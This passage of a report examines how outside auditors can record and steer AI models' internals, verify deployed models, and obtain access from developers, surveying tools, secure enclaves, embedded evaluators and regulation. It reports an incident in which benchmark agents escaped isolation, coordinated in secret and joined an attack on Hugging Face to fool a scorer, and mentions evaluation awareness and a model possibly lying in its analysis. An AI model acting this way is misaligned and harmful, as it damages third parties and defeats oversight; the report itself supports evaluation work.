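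Recording can even change what the model writes. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model's output with and without recording. Recording at most points left the output bit-for-bit identical. Recording the queries and keys, from which the model computes attention scores, changed the output slightly at 16-bit precision because the server could no longer merge the operations around them. An auditor should therefore record the same signals in every condition of an experiment, including the control.

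### The main tools and their speeds

With nnsight, a researcher writes an experiment as a set of operations that read or change a model's internals, and can run it locally or remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* pairs nnsight with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs such experiments on large open models. This is the most flexible arrangement, but nnsight was slow in the tests below.

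*vLLM-lens*, a plug-in for vLLM, is faster but supports fewer kinds of experiment. It uses the server's schedule to find each request's rows of activations. It steers on every GPU but records on only one, to avoid duplicates. It also connects to Inspect, the evaluation harness that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2024. A test's code lists the layers it needs in one extra field of the request and can include a steering vector in another. The activations come back with the model's reply, so one script can score what the model did and run a probe on the same response.

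In its developers' tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, vLLM-lens was about 8 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers when saving one layer's activations for 1,000 replies. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. It was also more than 10 times as fast as the version of nnsight then available for vLLM, though the developers note that a newer version roughly catches up on a single GPU. On 16 GPUs, they used it to test three lie-detection probes on 371 dialogues with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes.

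*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's plug-in, which reads a configuration file that lists the layers and token positions to record. The plug-in can also steer the model, with settings that can vary by request. Yu and colleagues found the previous version unusable. At one request per second, the wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in. That version paused the model to copy activations and prevented CUDA graph replay. The November 2026 version builds recording and steering into the graphs, so the old result probably no longer applies. Ko and colleagues call the remaining overhead small but don't give a figure.

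Two other groups have built tools that work with CUDA graphs. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) compiles probes and steering into the graph. DMI-Lib, by Yu and colleagues, copies activations into a separate buffer on the GPU and moves them out later, while the model keeps running.

| Tool | Tester | Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrigaMI | Blum and colleagues, its developers | Steer one layer | 1.2% |
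| nnsight | Blum and colleagues | Steer one layer | 154% |
| TransformerLens | Blum and colleagues | Steer one layer | 443% |
| DMI-Lib | Yu and colleagues, its developers | Copy out seven values per layer | 0.4% to 6.8% |
| PyTorch hooks | Yu and colleagues | Copy out seven values per layer | 34% to 60% |
| nnsight | Yu and colleagues | Copy out seven values per layer | 54% to 71% |

The two sets of percentages aren't comparable because Blum and colleagues measured against vLLM, while Yu and colleagues used a slower baseline, Hugging Face Transformers. Each group also built the tool that performed best in its own test. Still, both groups agree that most of the slowdown comes from Python code that interrupts the GPU, and that it is avoidable.

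An auditor running a few hundred short tests can tolerate a model running at less than half speed. The same slowdown would be unacceptable on the servers that customers use, where recording is the most direct way to examine the deployed model.

Goodfire needed activations from three billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking. It modified SGLang and ran existing text through the model, because a model can process many existing tokens at once but generates new ones one at a time. Goodfire therefore didn't need CUDA graphs, which mostly speed up generation. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could process all three billion in six hours.

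Auditors could adopt this method by generating responses with the model at full speed, then running the finished transcripts back through it to collect the activations. If the original run was steered, they would have to apply the same steering during the second pass.

### How much data activations produce

Consider a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, stored at two bytes per number. Each token produces

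$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.3 megabytes. A million tokens produce about 1.3 terabytes, of which a single layer accounts for about 16 gigabytes. Goodfire's three billion tokens at one layer took up roughly 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token, which is close to the 16 kilobytes per token in this example.

A million tokens is not much for an audit. A single counterfactual test with 300 runs in each of two conditions, at 2,000 tokens per run, uses 1.2 million.

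| What the server saves | Size for 600 runs |
|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 1.6 terabytes |
| One layer, every token | 20 gigabytes |
| One layer, last prompt token only | 10 megabytes |
| One four-byte probe score per token | 4.8 megabytes |

Moving the data is as much of a problem as storing it. At Goodfire's 14,000 tokens per second, saving every layer of the example model would mean moving 18 gigabytes per second. When Yu and colleagues used DMI-Lib to record 325 internal values at once, including full attention patterns, runs took about seven to eight times as long as normal because the connection between GPU and main memory was too slow.

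The obvious solution is to run the probe on the server and save only its scores. Blum and colleagues did this for a range of probes and steering methods on four open models, and throughput fell by an average of 1.8%. Sparse autoencoders are more demanding. Five of them took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs, and running them on five layers increased the time per token by 14% to 43%, depending on the model.

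If the auditor saves only scores, nobody can apply a better probe later. The scores are of little use if the probe turns out to have learned to recognise exam formatting, as Devbunova's did. A sensible compromise is to save scores for every token and full activations for one or two layers at selected tokens. The auditor should also keep the exact text, because anyone who can still run the same model can regenerate the other activations from it. Developers retire models, however, so an audit that may need checking years later should save more activations.

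Recording software also has to handle probes that can't keep up with the model. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe. The software lost about half of the 1,008 activations in each run when set to discard data rather than delay the model. It lost none when set to wait for the probe, but the model ran at less than half speed. An audit should normally use the waiting setting. If it can't, the log should list every gap so that missing readings aren't mistaken for low ones.

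### Sharing the signals without the weights

All of these tools require the user to be able to run the model. An outside auditor of a closed model usually can't, because sharing the weights would mean giving away the developer's product. There are several ways to supply internal signals while keeping the weights private, but each requires the auditor to take something on trust.

| Method | What the auditor gets | What the auditor must trust |
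|---|---|---|
| Activation interface | Activations from chosen layers and tokens | That they came from the stated model, layer and prompt |
| Probe-score interface | Scores from a probe on the server | The same, and that the server ran the agreed probe |
| Steerable endpoint | Text written under steering | That the server applied the vector as requested |
| On-site work | Use of the developer's own machines | That the machines run the real model and unaltered software |
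| Secure enclave | Results with a signed statement of what ran | The chip's maker and security, and the approved code |
| Cryptographic proof | Results with a proof that they follow from a fixed set of weights | That those are the right weights |

NDIF already offers the first kind of interface for open models, and *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart. A developer could run a similar service for its own closed models, with permissions that limit which layers an auditor may read and how often.

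Developers have some reason to worry about handing out activations in bulk, because activations help people copy a model. Yu and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate a larger one. The copies scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher on a reasoning test when they learned from the larger model's activations as well as its output probabilities. Those copies started from the larger model's layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much an outsider without the weights would gain.

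Probe scores reveal far less than activations do. But an auditor without activations can't train the probe, so the server must train it on the auditor's labelled prompts. The developer could then see what the auditor was looking for and might train its next model to evade detection.

A steerable endpoint accepts a vector along with the prompt. This is technically easy, since vLLM-lens and vLLM Hook both allow different steering for each request. An auditor can partly check that it works by sending a vector with an obvious effect, such as one built from the difference between French and English text. Something is wrong if the replies stay in English, but French replies show only that the server can steer, not that it applied the vector for evaluation awareness just as faithfully. Offering steering is risky for the developer because it can switch off a model's refusals, so the permission layer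 has to restrict who may use it.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site work, mainly because it gives the best control over sensitive material. They consider it unfeasible for now as a general requirement because of legal and political obstacles. On site, an auditor can inspect the server's configuration and compute a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The auditor still relies on the machine's operating system to report both accurately.

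A secure enclave, which is a part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter, removes much of that reliance. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider checks one. The outsider sends a random number. The processor hashes the code and settings that the enclave started with, then signs the hash and the random number together, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signature shows that the enclave is genuine, the hash shows which software it started with, and the random number shows that the response isn't an old one.

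*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to evaluations. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave, the enclave runs the auditor's code on the auditor's test data, and the signed report ties the result to hashes of the model, code and data. If the audit code included a probe, the report could also cover the probe's scores. The code would still have to be trustworthy, because an enclave will run a faulty probe as written. Well-resourced attackers may also extract secrets by measuring a chip's timing or power use. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought enclaves were the most promising way to protect a model during a remote evaluation, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

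*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme that reduces the load by checking only samples. The developer runs the model on ordinary hardware, divides the layers into blocks, and records hashes of the activations that enter and leave each block. The client then picks some blocks and recomputes them inside an enclave. Suppose there are ten blocks and the developer falsifies one in every request. A client who checks two at random has a 20% chance of catching this in one request and a 99% chance over twenty. The scheme works only if the developer commits to the hashes before learning which blocks the client will pick. Many probes read the activations between blocks, so the scheme could verify an internal reading as well as an answer.

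Cryptographic methods could in principle work without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, so an evaluator could test a model without seeing it unencrypted. Tlaie and Farrell say that it is not yet clear whether zero-knowledge proofs scale to the largest language models, and that homomorphic encryption is far from ready for them. Enclaves or supervised access are more realistic for audits in the near future.

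### Is the tested model the deployed one?

An auditor could verify every calculation and still have tested a model that no customer uses. This can happen without fraud. For example, Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot rather than the released model.

Comparing hashes is the simplest check, but developers often deploy a compressed copy of a model, which stores its weights less precisely and so has a different hash. *Attestable Audits* compresses the model inside the enclave, which then certifies that the copy was made from the original. The enclave can also attach a signed statement to a customer's reply, linking it to the audited model. The signed statement is the strongest of these checks, but the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves too.

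The weights are also only part of what customers get. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on coding services, lists other things a provider controls, including the system prompt, reasoning mode, sampling settings and number format. It finds that existing identity checks either wrongly flag honest providers who change such settings or miss models derived from the claimed one. It therefore makes the permitted configurations part of the claim and tests whether any one of them explains all the evidence. An audit report could likewise state which configurations its findings cover.

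If the developer offers no proof, the auditor can compare behaviour. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) computes how likely the claimed model would have been to write each reply. This requires the model's weights, so it suits open models better than closed ones. *KBF* (2026) needs only queries to compare a suspect service with an official reference. An auditor could use the evaluation endpoint as the reference and the public service as the suspect.

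Occasional substitution is harder to detect. If a provider answers 5% of requests with a cheaper model, an auditor who sends 60 requests has a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted reply, but still has to recognise it among the genuine ones. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) cautions that methods based only on output often perform poorly against realistic substitution. An auditor who relies on them should claim only that the two services behaved alike on the prompts tested.

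### One test from request to record

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model admits its mistakes in simulated office tasks only because it recognises a test. The auditor has a steerable endpoint, a vector that suppresses evaluation awareness, 19 control vectors and a probe for evaluation awareness at layer 40. The 20 vectors and an unsteered baseline make 21 conditions. Running each condition 300 times gives 6,300 runs, or 12.6 million tokens at 2,000 tokens per run. Saving the activations from every layer would take 16.5 terabytes, but the probe scores fit in about 50 megabytes.

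For each run, the harness picks a task and a condition and sends the prompt with the sampling settings, the steering vector and a request for probe scores. The permission layer confirms that this auditor may steer this model at these layers, and records the request. The server batches the prompt with other users' prompts, adds the vector only to the rows for this run, and applies the probe. When the model calls a tool, such as a spreadsheet, the harness runs it in an isolated environment and sends the result back as a new request with the same steering. At the end, a grader that isn't shown the condition decides whether the model admitted the mistake.

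The server's cache could spoil this experiment without producing an error message. Servers save and reuse calculations for text that several requests share. Every condition here starts with the same prompt, so a steered run could reuse calculations from an unsteered one and end up only partly steered. Blum and colleagues list this as an unsolved limitation of OrigaMI. The auditor should ask for the cache to be turned off or kept separate for each condition, and log the setting.

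To repeat or check the test, another team would need the following.

| Part of the test | What to log |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, checkpoint, number format |
| Server | Software versions, division across GPUs, batch and cache settings |
| Input | Exact tokens, including the system prompt and tool results, and any filters |
| Sampling | Temperature, cut-offs, length limit, random seed |
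| Steering | The vector and the prompts behind it, layers, tokens, strength, scaling rule |
| Probe | Weights, threshold, layer, exact point within the layer, tokens |
| Output | Full text and raw reasoning, probe scores, any saved activations |
| Failures | Timeouts, lost activations, abandoned and repeated runs |
| Grading | The grader's version, instructions and verdicts |
| Access | Who sent each request and when, and any refusals |

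Privacy can conflict with this list. One of Khatri's logging options removes prompt text by default, which is right for customers' conversations but would make an audit impossible to repeat. Invented office tasks avoid the conflict because they contain nobody's data. The auditor and developer also need to know that nobody has edited the log. Tlaie and Farrell suggest storing it on a blockchain, but the two sides could get much of the same protection by exchanging a hash of it at the end of each day.

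Even with a complete log, a second team may not get the same text. Batch size can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model picks, after which the two responses diverge. *CoRun* proposes padding to make a server's output deterministic, but few auditors will have enough control of the server to require it. The second team can instead feed the saved transcripts back through the model with the same steering and check that the probe scores closely match the originals. It can then rerun the whole test with new random seeds and check that the model admits its mistakes at the same rate as before, to within sampling error.

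## What keeps outside evaluators from model internals, and what access do they get?

An outside evaluator can read a closed model's internals or steer the model only if its developer agrees. During 2026 developers gave evaluators much more access, but mainly to transcripts, documents and staff. None of the arrangements described below clearly includes access to activations or steering, and the main rules in Europe and the United States don't clearly require either.

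### Developers' reasons, and the safeguards tried so far

The most serious worry is theft of the weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying and train away its refusals. But evaluators can read activations without being given the weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend structured access, in which the evaluator sends requests through an interface and the weights stay on the developer's machines. Researchers already use such interfaces every day with open models, which shows that the software works. But this is little evidence of how well an interface would resist an attacker, because nobody needs to steal the weights of an open model. Secure enclaves should resist attackers better, though they still require all parties to be online at the same time.

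Even if the weights are safe, the values an interface returns can reveal how a model is built. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Carlini and colleagues that works out details such as the length of a model's activations from its log-probabilities. The idea is simple. If an evaluator collects the logits for many prompts and sets them side by side in a table $Z$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then

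$$Z = W_U H, \qquad \text{rank}(Z) \le d$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and $H$ contains the activations, each a list of $d$ numbers. The rank counts how many of the table's columns are more than mixtures of the others. With activations of 4,096 numbers, the rank will normally climb to 4,096 and stop there, however many prompts the evaluator adds. (Log-probabilities differ from logits by one constant per prompt, which can raise the limit by one.)

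An evaluator who receives whole activations doesn't need to infer the model's width from the rank of a table of its outputs, because they can count the numbers in each activation. The developer can protect this detail by returning less. If the interface gives only the probabilities of the four options in a multiple-choice test, the table has four rows, so its rank can't exceed four and doesn't reveal the width. The developer has to fix the four tokens in advance, since an evaluator who could choose new ones each time could piece together the full list of probabilities. Probe scores reveal even less, so keeping the design secret is a weak reason to refuse a test that needs only scores.

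Goyal and colleagues note that companies also object on privacy grounds, but add that people have extracted training data through ordinary APIs. The privacy risk depends on whose text the evaluator uses. Activations from an invented office task contain no customer data unless the model memorised some in training, but an evaluator who wants to compare tests with real use needs activations from real conversations, which contain traces of what customers wrote. A developer could run the probe on those conversations itself and share only the spread of scores, though the evaluator would then have to trust the developer to run it properly.

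Misuse is a harder objection to defend, because developers have already accepted much of the risk. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who plans a cyberattack with a "helpful-only" model, one trained without the usual refusals. Yet developers have lent such models to outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 evaluations of helpful-only or unguarded versions by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A probe score doesn't let someone make the model do anything an ordinary user couldn't. Steering can switch off refusals, but a helpful-only model has few to switch off. Fear of misuse therefore doesn't explain why a developer would lend an evaluator an unguarded model but withhold its activations.

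Most of the proposed safeguards against leaks and misuse are ordinary office security, such as expiring accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements, escorts and on-site reading rooms. Banks, nuclear plants and drug manufacturers already admit inspectors, so these methods have a long record, though not with model internals.

Evaluators are also targets for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that no sensitive information got out. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes METR's precautions, which include using animal codenames for unreleased models, keeping a separate secret copy of its code for each evaluation, and letting only the people working on an evaluation see the model's replies. These precautions suit an evaluator that sends prompts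 from its own office, but one holding terabytes of activations would need considerably more protection, which is one argument for doing the work on the developer's premises.

An evaluator who works on site at several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, keeping them away from unrelated projects and imposing cooling-off periods. But few organisations can do this work. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and a long cooling-off period would stop it from comparing these developers.

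Giving outside evaluators access also takes staff time. Someone at the developer has to set up the access, answer questions and check what information leaves the company, often in the weeks before a release. Contract templates and a single liaison would reduce this work, and running evaluations continuously would avoid the rush before launch. Setting up an activation interface for a new model also takes engineering time, but most of that work is already done if the developer's own researchers use one.

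Developers may also fear reputational and legal damage if an evaluator discovers improprieties, a concern that Charnock, Williams and colleagues raise. They propose clear procedures for publication, redaction and legally compelled disclosure. No technical safeguard will remove this fear, because evaluations are meant to find problems.

### What access evaluators have received

Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some evaluators have since had longer and broader access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how, in early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at four companies, along with private information such as how the companies used those models. Around the same time, evaluators began working inside the companies.

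| When in 2026 | Where | Who and how long | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR employee, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal AI agents |
| July and August | OpenAI | Three researchers, six days | Transcripts and messages from the Hugging Face breach |
| August to October | Anthropic | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, eleven weeks | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
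| Published in October | OpenAI | One METR and one Redwood Research employee, three weeks | The system that monitors internal models for misalignment |
| From October | Anthropic | Six METR employees, ongoing | Models, safety practices and risk management |

The two monitoring exercises show that short visits can be useful, since each found previously unknown vulnerabilities. But the evaluators were attacking the software that watches the agents, which is different from examining a model's activations.

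### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that the agents could fool it.

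METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its investigation at OpenAI in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

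The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and a copy of the message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, including a version without safeguards. They could not query the other model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

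This ruled out any counterfactual test on the main model. The investigators could read an agent's reasons for joining the attack, but they couldn't remove the other agents' messages, rerun the agent and count how often it still joined. They also couldn't feed the transcripts back through the model to collect activations. METR doesn't list activations among its main data sources for either model.

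Activations might not have helped much with the seven questions, because the agents wrote freely about cheating in their raw reasoning, and the investigators could quote them recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigation's scope excluded the harder questions of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR would include both in a full inquiry, which could take weeks or months. The first is a counterfactual question, and answering it well would require running the model.

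Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is a reasonable security measure, but investigators then lose their best opportunity to learn why the attack happened. A developer could keep a copy in an isolated environment where investigators can rerun it. The developer would need to plan this before an incident, because during one the people in charge will understandably want the model switched off.

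The inquiry also shows that evaluators can be given more data than they have the capacity to analyze. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using roughly $400,000 in free credits. The model missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the incident under investigation, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. If the three investigators had also been given every activation from those runs, they would have depended on the model even more.

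OpenAI deserves some credit for expanding the investigators' access. The original plan was a single two-day visit with a selected set of about 285 transcripts. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for the message board. METR estimates that the final set covers a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But the investigators had no right to return, so this improvement depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

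OpenAI also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private report, and METR paraphrased the rest. OpenAI removed some context about how the internal model had been trained and used. METR says that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Evaluators like these, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, are called embedded evaluators. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

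Syzov (2026) reports the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

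The reported terms don't specify whether the tools include activations or steering. They compare METR's access with that of the risk assessment teams, who may work mostly from other people's results. Parity with Anthropic's alignment researchers would give METR both activations and steering, because those researchers use both. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend a more demanding standard, giving evaluators the same access as employees doing similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators could also request anything further, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. METR could clear up the uncertainty in its next report by stating which internal values its staff read and whether they steered a model themselves.

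METR's first large report from inside Anthropic was about the speed of AI research, so it doesn't settle what access METR gets to model internals. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, none of which requires reading a model's internals.

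The public may see little of what an embedded evaluator learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. It had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October.

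METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than disclosing nothing, but readers still have to take the conclusion largely on METR's word. They would have the same problem with findings based on internal signals if a developer classed the layer, the probe or the steering vector as information about architecture. An agreement on access to activations should specify in advance which of these details the evaluator may publish.

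### What the rules require

The rules require some developers to have their models tested or their practices audited, but specify much less about what the tester must be able to see.

| Rule | Required | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, and the Commission can demand access for an evaluation of its own | How deep the Commission's access should go in a given case |
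| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must, with some exceptions, have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with "appropriate" access | Whether that access includes activations or steering |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors and pay for a yearly independent audit of compliance | Whether the auditor tests the model at all |
| California SB 53 | Developers must report critical safety incidents | What outside investigators may examine afterwards |
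| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | How much access an outside evaluator receives |

The Code of Practice is the closest thing to a rule on access for independent evaluators. It is a voluntary code that explains how companies can comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Appendix 3.1 calls for rigorous evaluations, and Appendix 3.2 calls for methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers. Appendix 3.4 covers evaluation teams' resources, and Apollo Research interprets it to mean that adequate access for in-house evaluators includes raw reasoning, activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate". Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluations.

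An outsider could argue that an evaluation under Appendix 3.5 should meet the same standards as an internal one, and so needs the same access. A developer could reply that "as appropriate" leaves the decision to the company. Under the Code, an appropriate measure may follow best practice, match the state of the art or go beyond it. Charnock and colleagues map these three standards to their access levels, AL1 to AL3. AL1, the level for best practice, includes no activations, so on that reading a signatory could withhold all activations and still claim to have followed best practice. However, the Code doesn't contain these levels, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change over time.

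The European Commission has a stronger right of access than any private evaluator. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose a fine on a provider that refuses, of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article doesn't mention activations, but "suitable technical means" could plausibly include an activation interface or a steerable endpoint. Evaluators the Commission hasn't appointed can't use this power.

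American state law gives outside evaluators less access. Illinois's yearly audits, due to begin in 2028, will check whether a developer has complied with the law, and an auditor might do that largely from documents. California's reporting duty under SB 53 didn't apply when agents broke into Hugging Face during a benchmark test. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

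Most access therefore still depends on company policy. In the safety frameworks quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". A company can keep these promises without giving evaluators access to model activations.

### The Apollo Research and AVERI proposal

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on auditing frontier AI, proposed a more definite, three-part standard for evaluating loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.

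Under the first part, evaluators would receive, at minimum, raw reasoning, activations, all relevant tools, permission to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Under the second, a developer that uses steering to suppress evaluation awareness in its own safety tests would have to offer outside evaluators an endpoint that does the same. Under the third, outside evaluators would get access equivalent to any that internal evaluators relied on, unless the developer could show that it was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well.

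Apollo Research suggests that the EU could adopt these measures by clarifying what "state of the art" access means in the Code. American agencies could require the same measures when buying frontier AI for high-stakes uses. Either route would let a regulator or customer check what is now left to the developer's judgement.

The argument for access to internals rests on evaluation awareness. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes and a system that puts activations into words found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. If those readings were right, an evaluator with only the written reasoning would have missed most cases of awareness, but nobody knows the readings' error rate. Apollo Research also says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and always materially affects black-box results.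 The evidence doesn't support such a strong assumption, since editing awareness into or out of the reasoning changed o3's behaviour but made little difference in some open models.

There is a stronger case for giving evaluators steerable endpoints than for giving all of them activations. In AuditBench and CHIVE, tools that read activations often gave auditors no more than they could get from questions or transcripts. Steering lets an evaluator measure behaviour under conditions that prompts may be unable to create. Its results need careful controls, since the bookshelf vector changed blackmail rates in GLM-5. The endpoint should therefore accept evaluators' vectors as well as the developer's, so that outsiders can repeat the developer's experiments with their own controls.

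Parity has practical advantages. A developer that has published results from a method in its own system card can hardly claim that the method is too immature for outsiders to use. The software and trained tools also already exist, so giving outsiders access takes less extra work.

But parity also rewards developers that do less internal testing. A company that never steers its models doesn't have to give outside evaluators a steerable endpoint, and one that dislikes sharing its tools could stop using them in formal evaluations. The fixed minimum prevents this for activations but not for steering. A regulator could fix this by requiring a steerable endpoint for the most capable models, whether or not the developer steers them internally.

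Charnock and colleagues would ask for less access in most cases, reserving full white-box access mainly for step changes in capability and for releases that depend on the evaluation's results. The disagreement is partly about cost. Saving deep access for the few models that matter most would make sense if developers had to build a new secure system for each evaluation. But once an interface exists, offering it for every major release costs much less, and evaluators can practise on lower-stakes models.

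### A few embedded teams or many independent auditors

Developers tend to give deep access to only a few evaluators, because they can vet and supervise only a limited number of people. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small group of embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a large body of outside auditors with more independence and less access.

Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, while an outside auditor with ordinary access has only a 10% chance. Ten outside auditors who work independently would find it with probability

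$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

so together they would do slightly better than the embedded team. This advantage disappears if they all try the same tests, or if the flaw leaves no trace in the outputs. A hundred auditors with no chance of detecting it individually have no chance collectively. Large numbers are most valuable for flaws that someone can provoke with the right prompt, and those include many of the flaws that matter.

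Outsiders can also choose their own questions. For example, peralice didn't need Anthropic's approval to run a honeypot experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 or publish the write-up. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If only six people can run an experiment, it is hard for anyone else to repeat.

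Embedded evaluators face subtler pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for its assessments, although it accepted free use of their models, but it still needs developers to give it access. METR stands by the conclusions of its report on the Hugging Face breach, but says its researchers were aware that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

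The same pressure shaped an earlier project with four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the need for good relations influenced the design, for example by giving participants a "silent exit" option. Redactions also removed some supporting details without any note in the text. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure also shows that even an evaluator that takes no fee faces this pressure.

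Financial interests could make embedded evaluators less independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate models and test safeguards from inside Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's reputation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

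Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike METR, which is at Anthropic by invitation, those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose ways to make evaluators less dependent on the developer. Evaluators would agree on their access rights and legal protections in advance, keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They would take serious unresolved problems to the developer's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

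Embedded and outside evaluators could also split the work. An outside auditor using a steerable endpoint can't tell whether the server applied the right vector to the right model. An embedded evaluator could check this on the developer's machines and publish a signed confirmation, while many outside auditors design and run the experiments. The embedded team would then have fewer judgement calls to make, and others could more easily notice if it made a mistake or favoured the developer.

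## How could internal signals count towards an audit's verdict?

An outside auditor with access to internal signals must decide how much weight to give them. For example, a model might report its own serious errors in 98% of simulated office tasks, while a probe for evaluation awareness gives high readings throughout. The auditor could pass the model based on its behaviour, fail it based on the probe readings, or pass it but make a narrower claim. Proposals differ mainly on whether a reading can determine the verdict by itself or only justify further testing.

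### Behaviour first

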